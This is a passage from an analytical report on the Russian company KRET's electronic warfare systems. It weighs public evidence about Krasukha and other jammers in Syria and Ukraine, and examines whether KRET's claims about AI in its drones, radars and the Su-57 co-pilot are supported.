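The Russian military has credited electronic warfare with stopping drones in Syria at least twice. In January 2018, 13 homemade drones attacked Russian bases, ten at Hmeimim and three at the naval facility in Tartus. The defence ministry said electronic warfare units intercepted six and Pantsir air-defence systems destroyed the other seven. *#PutinAtWar*, an investigation by DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital research team, criticised the ministry's later briefing for giving no concrete evidence of the drones' routes and origin.

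The ministry did not name the jammer. StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2018), a thinly sourced article, credits Silok, a newly arrived system designed mainly to jam the link between a drone and its operator. That explanation fits poorly with the ministry's account that the drones followed pre-programmed routes, since such drones don't need an operator. They may need GPS, however, so C4ADS suggests that the jamming may have targeted satellite navigation.

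On 1 February 2020 more drones approached Hmeimim from Idlib. Major General Yuri Borenkov said the base's electronic warfare systems "took over control" of them and deactivated their control systems, with no casualties or damage. Defense Mirror's *Russian Electronic Warfare System Brings Down Hostile Drones in Syria* (2020) called this the first such report from the Russian command, although there had been one in 2018. The article ran a KRET photograph of Krasukha and described its abilities, but said the military had not disclosed which system was used. Cheap attack drones rarely carry a radar for Krasukha-4 to jam, and their usual control frequencies lie outside its reported band, so Borenkov's statement may be true even if no KRET system was involved.

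### What monitors saw in Donbas

On 28 July 2018, monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) flew a small drone near Chornukhyne, in separatist-held territory south-west of Luhansk in eastern Ukraine. They saw Krasukha-2 together with Leer-3, which uses drones to jam mobile phones; Repellent-1, an anti-drone system; and Bylina, a new electronic warfare system. The monitors did not see the systems when a drone flew over the same area on 2 August.

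DFRLab's *#MinskMonitor* called this the first confirmed sighting of Krasukha-2 in Donbas, and DFRLab knew of no confirmed Krasukha-4 in Ukraine at that time. But it questioned how the monitors had recognised Bylina, since hardly any photographs of that system existed. Krasukha-2 was easier to identify because pictures of it had been public since 2013. Of the four, Rostec listed only Krasukha-2 among KRET's products in 2024.

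Ukraine's military said the four systems were there to jam drones. Krasukha-2 might be able to disrupt a control link at 2.4 gigahertz, but it would be excessive for a job the Russians had brought Repellent-1 to do. The OSCE drone flew over all four systems and still delivered its pictures, though the crews may have had them switched off.

Other jamming did occur in Donbas. The monitors told the news agency AFP that someone had jammed their drones "dozens" of times, and they had photographed Zhitel near the front in 2015 and 2016. Ukrainian troops in Crimea could not use their radios and phones for hours in 2014, according to Foreign Policy, which the Center for Public Integrity quotes. The American Raven drones sent to Ukraine were so easy to jam and intercept that, according to an adviser to Ukraine's military, most were in storage by 2016. These effects suggest equipment that jams communications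 and navigation, and none of the accounts connects them with Krasukha.

### The container from Makariv

In March 2022 Ukrainian forces reportedly captured part of a Krasukha-4 at Makariv, about 50 kilometres from central Kyiv. Photographs showed a damaged container lying on its side under branches. @UAWeapons, a Twitter account that tracks weapons, was among the first to identify it as the system's command post, and The War Zone's *Ukraine Just Captured Part Of One Of Russia's Most Capable Electronic Warfare* agreed that this was likely. There was no sign of the truck that had carried the container or of the system's second vehicle, which holds the jamming equipment.

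The container could still be valuable because its software might show how the system sorts signals and chooses a response, and its wiring and components might show what Russian factories can produce. Without the transmitter and antennas, though, engineers could not directly measure the jammer's power or range. The Telegraph reported on 23 March that the container would probably go to the American base at Ramstein in Germany and then to the United States. The newspaper described only a plan, though later accounts sometimes present the transfer as fact.

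The capture shows that Russia took Krasukha-4 towards Kyiv, but not that it worked there. Kelsey Atherton, writing for the Center for Public Integrity, thought it would have stopped Ukrainian drones from directing artillery at the Russian column. The War Zone suggested that it was there to hide Russian units from radar. This is more convincing, because a small drone with a camera has no radar to jam.

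The closest thing to a report of Krasukha doing its intended job comes from the same month. A CNN crew flew on a NATO E-3 AWACS aircraft near Poland's borders with Ukraine and Belarus, and reported that the Russians had been trying to jam its radar. KRET built Krasukha-2 to jam that kind of radar. But CNN did not identify the jammer, and it called the interference "annoying", which does not suggest that it disabled the radar.

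Ukrainian forces have also recovered equipment from Khibiny, KRET's defensive aids suite for fighters. Engineers can study it, as they can the container, but the loss of an aircraft carrying Khibiny doesn't prove that the system failed. The aircraft may have been hit by a heat-seeking missile, for example, which radar jamming doesn't affect.

### Was Russian jamming overrated in 2022?

In the first weeks of the invasion, Russian jamming did not seem to cripple Ukraine's defences, though many analysts had expected it to. Jamestown Foundation's *EW Hype* found "few if any recorded successes" for Russia's many electronic warfare systems. It suggested that the systems might be interfering with Russia's own radars and radios, and noted that Russian troops were using insecure radios and even mobile phones. *The Underwhelming Performance Of Russian Land Forces Electronic Warfare* gives a similar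 verdict on the period up to the Russian withdrawal from around Kyiv in early April.

Later research found the jammers more effective. The War Zone's *Russia's Electronic Warfare Capabilities Have Had Mixed Results Against Ukraine* describes Russia jamming Ukrainian radars and radios to support its airborne assault on Hostomel airport, but notes that the available information is fragmentary and possibly biased. In November 2022, Bronk and his RUSI colleagues Nick Reynolds and Jack Watling published a study of the air war, which Business Insider summarised. They found that Russian jamming disrupted Ukraine's air-defence radars and communications in the first days, but also disrupted Russia's own communications.

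RUSI's *The latest in the battle of jamming with electronic beams* (2023) quotes the study's description of this as "serious electronic fratricide". Russian units greatly reduced their jamming after the first two days. By the end of the first week, their inability to communicate threatened the operation more than Ukrainian surface-to-air missiles did. The equipment could evidently produce strong effects, but the army failed to coordinate its use with fast-moving columns that needed the same frequencies. Analysts who looked for successes a few weeks later may also have missed the early ones, because jamming a radar leaves no visible wreckage.

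This criticism applies to KRET only in part. Krasukha reportedly jams frequencies well above those used by army voice radios, so other systems probably caused most of the trouble with Russian communications. Jamestown's suggestion about interference with Russian radars is more relevant, because fighters and air-defence systems use frequencies that Krasukha can jam. Such interference would also contradict Rostec's claim that Krasukha leaves friendly aircraft unaffected, but Jamestown offered it only as a possible explanation. The War Zone wrote in March 2022 that Russia seemed to be using systems like Krasukha-4 sparingly, perhaps for fear of losing them. If so, the early campaign was a poor test of KRET's largest jammers.

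### After the front settled

EurAsian Times' *Russia 'Smashing' 330 Ukrainian UAVs Per Day* relayed a RUSI finding that by 2023 Ukraine was losing nearly 10,000 drones a month and Russia had electronic warfare systems about every 10 kilometres along the front. On a front of 1,000 kilometres, that would mean about 100 systems and roughly three lost drones per system per day. The newspaper attributes all the losses to jamming, but small drones also crash, run out of battery and get shot down, so jamming probably caused only some of them.

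Jamming is easier on a settled front because commanders can choose positions in advance, agree on which frequencies to reserve for their own units, and replace radios with buried cable. None of this requires better equipment than Russia had in 2022, so its later success after a poor start doesn't imply that the equipment improved.

RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* reports that leaked American documents indicated Russian jamming might be causing some JDAMs, American bombs with GPS guidance kits, to miss their targets in Ukraine. A JDAM that loses GPS can continue on inertial sensors, but it is less accurate. As at Hmeimim, the affected frequencies lie outside the reported bands of both Krasukhas, so another jammer is the more likely cause.

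Much of the contest over small drones has since moved to cheap jammers that protect a single trench or vehicle. One Ukrainian model, Kulbaba, works over about 150 metres, a small fraction of Krasukha's advertised range. Such a jammer needs little power because the drone flies close to it, and it is cheap enough for an army to lose. In July 2024 the commander of Ukraine's ground forces, Oleksandr Pavliuk, claimed that electronic warfare had suppressed 7,916 Russian drones in one week. The count comes from an interested party, but it suggests that this kind of fighting depends little on a few large trucks. KRET may be involved in it too, since Ukrainian intelligence listed anti-drone systems among the holding's products in September 2026. The RUSI figures cover all Russian jamming, so they do not show how many drones KRET's equipment stopped.

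Both armies also fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre back to the pilot. Commands and video travel through the fibre, so neither a trench jammer nor a Krasukha can disrupt the link by radio, and a pilot steering by camera doesn't need GPS. Defenders have to find the drone and stop it with nets or gunfire. The fibre does limit the drone's range, and it can snag or break.

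## What does KRET say artificial intelligence does, and what supports it?

Since 2017 KRET has promised drones that make their own decisions, a helicopter that commands a swarm of them, and a radar that recognises targets better. It has said little about the software behind these promises. "Artificial intelligence" could mean at least three kinds of software, which differ in how engineers build them and how they fail.

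Fixed automation follows a procedure that an engineer has fully specified, like an autopilot that holds a set height. People also write expert rules, but these imitate a specialist's judgement. For example, if a radar keeps its beam on the aircraft and sends pulses quickly, the software treats it as a fire control radar and jams it first. In machine learning, a training program fits the rules to labelled examples. Such software can handle cases that nobody wrote a rule for, but its behaviour is hard to predict when a case is unlike the examples.

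Russia's official definition of AI is broad enough to cover much of this. Zysk (2023), in *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities*, quotes it as "technological solutions capable of mimicking human cognition" and doing intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Russian military writers distinguish "automation" from "intellectualisation", which includes machine learning, and Zysk finds that Russia is further ahead with automation. But the term AI is used so loosely that even the Soviet-era Granit anti-ship missile is credited with AI algorithms. A KRET product described as using AI therefore doesn't necessarily use machine learning.

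### Where machine learning could help a jammer

Engineers can automate every step from receiving a radar pulse to responding to it without machine learning, though machine learning could improve some steps.

| Step | Without machine learning | What machine learning could add |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring pulses | Standard signal processing | Better detection of faint or overlapping pulses |
| Separating emitters | Grouping by direction and frequency, then finding a regular interval | Grouping pulses from radars that vary their frequency and interval |
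| Matching the threat library | Comparing measurements with stored values | Little, if the library is good |
| Classifying unknown signals | Expert rules about general features | An estimate based on similar signals |
| Recommending a response | A table of threats and responses | A prediction of which response will work |

Matching a signal to a library entry takes only simple arithmetic. For example, a library might list a radar that transmits at 9,400 megahertz and sends a pulse every 500 microseconds, and the receiver's typical errors might be 5 megahertz and 2 microseconds. A signal at 9,405 megahertz with an interval of 502 microseconds differs from the entry by one typical error on each measurement, so the computer accepts the match. If the interval is 650 microseconds, it differs by 75 typical errors, and the computer rejects the match.

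The rejected signal may come from a new radar or from an unrecorded mode of a known one. Machine learning could help most here, because a trained classifier could detect that the signal resembles those of tracking radars and warn the crew. However, a simple classifier always assigns one of the labels it was trained on, so it will mislabel a new kind of radar unless engineers add an "unknown" label. Training also requires recordings of hostile radars, and the modes that an enemy saves for wartime are the hardest to record.

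Learning which response works is even harder, because the jammer's crew cannot see the enemy's radar screen. They can only infer success from clues, such as the radar switching from tracking back to searching.

Western companies have been working on the same problem. In Popular Science's *BAE Systems Wants To Defeat Jammers With Thinking Machines*, Joshua Niedzwiecki, an engineer at the British arms company BAE Systems, recalled how American forces learned in Vietnam what the radar of the Soviet SA-2 missile system looked like. The industry calls the use of jammers that learn and adapt "cognitive electronic warfare", and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AI and machine learning take center stage in electronic warfare* (2025) describes major defence programmes that are adopting it. KRET describes its own jammers more modestly. Rychag's threat database and Krasukha-4's automatic control could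 both work with fixed automation and expert rules.

### A swarm by 2022 and a helicopter by 2025

KRET's early promises about AI concerned drones. In September 2017, Vladimir Mikheyev predicted that within five years Russia would have a swarm of "intellectual drones" that could make decisions, fight and do reconnaissance. According to TASS's *Russia may create 'drone swarms' capable of making decisions in 5 years* (2017), KRET was then researching "individual components" of AI. Developers had already made devices weighing one or two kilograms that aimed the weapons of small drones.

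The deadline was September 2022, and there is no public sign that KRET or anyone else in Russia met it. In 2021 Chatham House, a British think tank, wrote that people still remotely controlled all of Russia's drones and ground robots except experimental prototypes. In December 2022 President Vladimir Putin told defence officials that Russia needed to create a wide range of AI-enabled drones and ways to use them, including in swarms. Zysk cites the speech as evidence of Russia's priorities, but it suggests that the swarm Mikheyev had predicted did not yet exist.

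A basic drone swarm can divide up its targets using fixed automation, without AI. Each drone calculates how long it would take to reach each target, shares the results with the others, and leaves a target to whichever drone can get there soonest. It's harder to recognise the targets, and to keep the drones in contact while someone is jamming their radios.

Givi Dzhandzhgava, KRET's deputy head for research on onboard equipment, gave the company's second deadline at the HeliRussia exhibition in May 2018. Asked when Russia would have a helicopter that could control a swarm of drones, he replied that by 2025 "we should both test these technologies and make a breakthrough". Russian Aviation's *KRET to develop helicopter capable of controlling a swarm of drones* (2018) reported his answer as KRET expecting to complete the work by 2025, which is a firmer commitment than he made.

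By the end of 2025 KRET had exhibited a radar that it said could control drones, but there is no public record of a helicopter using it to command a swarm. Drone control was still a future role even for the two-seat Su-57, Russia's newest fighter. The head of United Aircraft Corporation (UAC), Sukhoi's parent company, said in September 2026 that the aircraft was in testing and would be a "future" airborne command post (Рутковская, 2026, *Гендиректор ОАК Бадеха рассказал о новом качестве Су-57*).

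KRET has made more visible progress with civilian drones. In July 2026 it exhibited the Saturn 10 and Saturn 30 in Kazan, and SeaNews' *Rostec Presents Drones for Monitoring and Cargo Delivery* (2026) reported that both navigate autonomously with computer vision and AI. They plausibly use machine learning, since engineers now use it for most computer vision. But both models were still in flight tests nearly nine years after Mikheyev's prediction, and the announcement did not describe them as a swarm.

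### What does Arbalet-AM recognise?

Arbalet-AM, a radar for helicopters and aeroplanes that can also control drones, is the KRET product with the most specific AI claim. Its antenna is an active phased array, a panel of many small transmitters and receivers that steers the beam electronically. Rostec presented the radar at the Dubai Airshow in November 2025. Rostec's press service, as reported by www1.ru's *Для самолётов и вертолётов* (2025), said the radar was harder to detect without losing range and could work under heavy jamming.

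KRET exhibited the radar again at Zhuhai in China. Its press service told Life.ru in December 2026 that AI makes target recognition more reliable and shortens the time the crew needs to decide. It also said the radar covers all directions, warns of approaching missiles and detects thunderclouds at 250 kilometres or more. Lenta.ru carried the story the same day but took the information from Life.ru, so it adds no independent support.

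Defense Mirror's *New AESA Radar to Add Teeth to Russian Attack Helicopters* (2025) describes Arbalet-AM's synthetic aperture mode, which combines radar echoes from many points along the flight path to form a detailed image of the ground. Software can then try to classify the objects in the image. Machine learning is a sensible choice for this because a vehicle's radar image changes with the viewing angle, and it would be hard to write rules for every case. But that variation makes the software hard to train. A classifier trained only on images of tanks on an open test range may also do badly when they stand under trees or beside buildings.

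The article compares Arbalet-AM with Rezets, the radar of the Ka-52M attack helicopter. The manufacturer of Rezets says it can detect a group of tanks at 45 kilometres and a railway bridge at 100. Detection ranges don't show how often software could tell a tank from a lorry, and KRET does not appear to have published an error rate or a test of Arbalet-AM's recognition software. The exhibit in Dubai was a model, and it was unclear whether the radar would replace Rezets or equip only helicopters on special missions.

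An error rate would be useful only if KRET also said how common real targets were in the test. Suppose a radar examines 10,000 objects, 100 of them targets, and its classifier is right 95% of the time about both targets and other objects. It correctly flags 95 targets, but it also flags 495 of the other 9,900 objects. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, about 16%, are real.

In general, if p is the share of objects that are targets and a is the classifier's accuracy on both classes, the share of alarms that are real is:

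ap / (ap + (1 − a)(1 − p))

| Share of objects that are targets | Real alarms at 95% accuracy | Real alarms at 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 50% |
| 10% | 68% | 92% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% |

A manufacturer could therefore get an impressive result by testing on equal numbers of tanks and lorries, although most of the alarms a crew saw over real countryside would be false. Overall accuracy can also mislead, because if 1% of objects are targets, software that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time.

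Even the classifier with 16% real alarms could save the crew work, since they would check 590 objects instead of 10,000. But it would miss five targets, and letting it fire without a check would be dangerous. The claim about faster decisions needs a separate test in which the same crews work with and without the software. The test needs to count wrong decisions as well as measure time, because a crew could decide quickly by trusting every alarm.

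### Whose electronic co-pilot?

"Electronic co-pilot" is a Russian publicity term for onboard software that takes over routine flying tasks and advises the pilot. Accounts of the Su-57 have used the idea for years, and most can be traced to Sukhoi and UAC rather than KRET.

In April 2017 Sukhoi began flight tests of a new computer system for the aircraft, then called the T-50. Aviation Today's *UAC's Sukhoi Begins Flight Tests of Baguette Replacement for PAK FA* (2017) reported that the system's central computer could do the work of a pilot, a navigator and a flight engineer. The chief designer was Dmitry Gribov of Sukhoi. Air Recognition's *Sukhoi starts testing new IMA BK FMS on Russia's PAK FA fighter* lists Russia's industry and trade ministry among the customers.

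KRET had some part in the wider avionics. In 2018 Sukhoi engineers, in cooperation with KRET, described the system to Avionics International. Before each flight, the ground crew loads a program with intelligence data, the target's coordinates and information about its weapons. The computer can then plan a route and recognise targets automatically, and the pilot or commanders can adjust the program during the mission. The engineers said the onboard software has more than 4 million lines of code. None of this requires machine learning, because route planning is a standard calculation and the computer could recognise many targets by comparing them with stored data.

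Air Recognition (2021) used "electronic second pilot" simply as a name for the Su-57's powerful onboard computer. In the same article, Sukhoi's head of cockpit design said the pilot could in theory let the aircraft fly itself from take-off until the landing approach. By 2025, the publicity used the term AI for much the same functions. A UAC source told the defence publication Janes that the company had planned a "second electronic pilot system" since the early days of the Su-57. Kadidal (2025), in *LIMA 2025*, reports that the system handles waypoint navigation and manages the aircraft's systems. An official from Rosoboronexport, Russia's arms export agency, added that it gives the pilot tips in certain situations, but would not discuss tests.

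The UAC source said that the release of weapons "remains with the human pilot", which would make the system a decision aid. Earlier accounts are less clear. Sukhoi's engineers said in 2018 that the central computer controlled all the aircraft's systems, including its weapons. Both statements can be true if the computer selects and prepares a missile and the pilot gives the order to fire. In November 2025 First Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov said that one person could not make decisions, fly the aircraft and control its weapons at once, so AI "actively participates" alongside the pilot (www1.ru, *Лётчик Су-57 не останется один*, 2025). He did not make clear how much of the weapons work the software does.

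Sukhoi has since built a two-seat Su-57, which first flew on 19 May 2026. In August, РИА Новости's *Двухместный Су-57 смогут использовать как пункт управления беспилотниками* (2026) reported that Sukhoi director Mikhail Strelets said it could serve as a control post for drones. According to MiGFlug's *Russia Says Its Two-Seat Su-57 Will Fly Combat AI* (2026), a company blog post summarising a TASS report, Sukhoi will also use the aircraft to test its own combat AI. Sukhoi has not disclosed how the AI works, how much it will decide or when it will be ready. The second seat is partly for training, but it also suggests that Sukhoi doesn't yet trust software to manage a group of drones for a pilot flying alone.

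KRET mainly supplies Sukhoi's aircraft with equipment around this software. Staykov and Watling (2025) trace inertial navigation systems and Khibiny jammers to companies in the KRET group in *Vulnerabilities in Sukhoi Production*. Defense Mirror's *Rostec's KRET to Provide Avionics for Russia's Checkmate Jet* reports that a KRET design bureau developed a head-up display and a panoramic touchscreen for Checkmate, another new Russian fighter. Such displays may show the co-pilot's advice, but no available account says that KRET wrote the software that produces it.

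Another of the Su-57's AI products, which Airforce Technology describes as an "AI-powered" communications suite, comes from NPP Polet, a company in the Ruselectronics holding. The suite's features include error-resistant coding and interleaving. Interleaving shuffles the symbols of a message so that a burst of jamming damages scattered symbols, which the receiver can reconstruct, instead of a whole passage. Engineers used both techniques long before the current interest in AI.

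### Bylina belongs to Ruselectronics

Bylina, which OSCE monitors reported in Donbas in 2018, assigns targets to other jamming stations but doesn't jam anything itself. It is often cited as proof that AI already runs Russian jamming. Thomas writes that it identifies radios, radars and satellites within seconds and chooses which stations should suppress them. www1.ru's *Видят даже спутники* (2023) says that AI controls Bylina, and that its five trucks can direct dozens of stations without an operator intervening.

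The same article attributes Bylina to Ruselectronics. It lists seven systems that Bylina can direct, including Zhitel and Leer-3, but not Krasukha. Bylina is therefore poor evidence for AI in KRET's products, even if the other claims about it are true. The article also notes that there was no official confirmation of Bylina's use at the front.

Bylina's task may not need machine learning either. With ten jammers and ten targets, there are about 3.6 million ways to give each jammer a different target. If engineers can score how well each jammer suits each target, a standard algorithm from the 1950s can find the best combination without trying them all. Engineers could base the scores on distance, frequency and power, with expert rules to protect friendly radios.

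It is also uncertain how much Bylina decides on its own. O. G. Nikitin, a Russian officer cited by Thomas, described a decision-support system for electronic warfare that would offer the commander one or more plans and leave the choice to him. In press accounts, Bylina issues orders itself. Experts cited in the newspaper Izvestiya said Bylina could make electronic warfare 40% to 50% more efficient, but Chatham House, which repeats the figure, does not explain what they measured.

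### Could KRET build useful AI?

Many analysts doubt that Russia can develop advanced military AI. Chatham House noted in 2021 that American researchers had published 58 times as many machine-learning papers as Russian ones between 2010 and 2018, and that Russia relied on foreign equipment to make chips. Some experts it cited did not expect AI to suddenly improve Russian electronic warfare. In 2023 Zysk also cited corruption, unpredictable funding, the departure of skilled workers and restricted access to foreign technology as obstacles. But both Chatham House and Zysk warned against dismissing Russia's efforts.

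More recent assessments deal mainly with aircraft and factories. Staykov and Watling found in November 2025 that Sukhoi's suppliers depended on imported materials and machinery and that low pay made it hard to keep staff. Many Russian aircraft flew without KRET's Khibiny early in the 2022 invasion, partly because the industry had not delivered enough units on time. In RUSI's *Russia Is Trying to Make Its Disappointing Su-57 a Six-Gen Fighter Jet* (2026), Justin Bronk thought it very unlikely that Russia could turn the Su-57 into a viable sixth-generation fighter. His reasons were size, endurance and weapons capacity, so his assessment has little bearing on a software assistant for the existing aircraft.

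A modest decision aid is much easier to build than an autonomous swarm. For example, a small neural network, a common form of machine learning, could take five measurements of a radar pulse, pass them through two layers of 64 units and choose between ten types of radar. This takes about 5,000 multiplications per pulse, or 500 million a second at 100,000 pulses a second, which an ordinary processor can manage. Recognising objects in radar images takes far more computing, but engineers can do the most demanding part, the training, on the ground.

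There is also practical demand for such software. Staykov and Watling report that Russian pilots have made better use of synthetic aperture images during the war to find targets and assess damage. Arbalet-AM's classifier is supposed to speed up this kind of work. Kozlov and Slyusar (2024), two researchers at a Ukrainian defence institute, also argue for putting AI into electronic warfare equipment.

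Data may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. Chatham House pointed out that Russia's habit of testing new weapons in combat could supply material for training algorithms, and the war in Ukraine has brought Russian receivers within range of many Western radars. But a recording is of limited use for training a classifier until someone identifies the radar that produced it. This is hardest for new radars and rarely used modes, which are the cases where KRET would most need a classifier's help.
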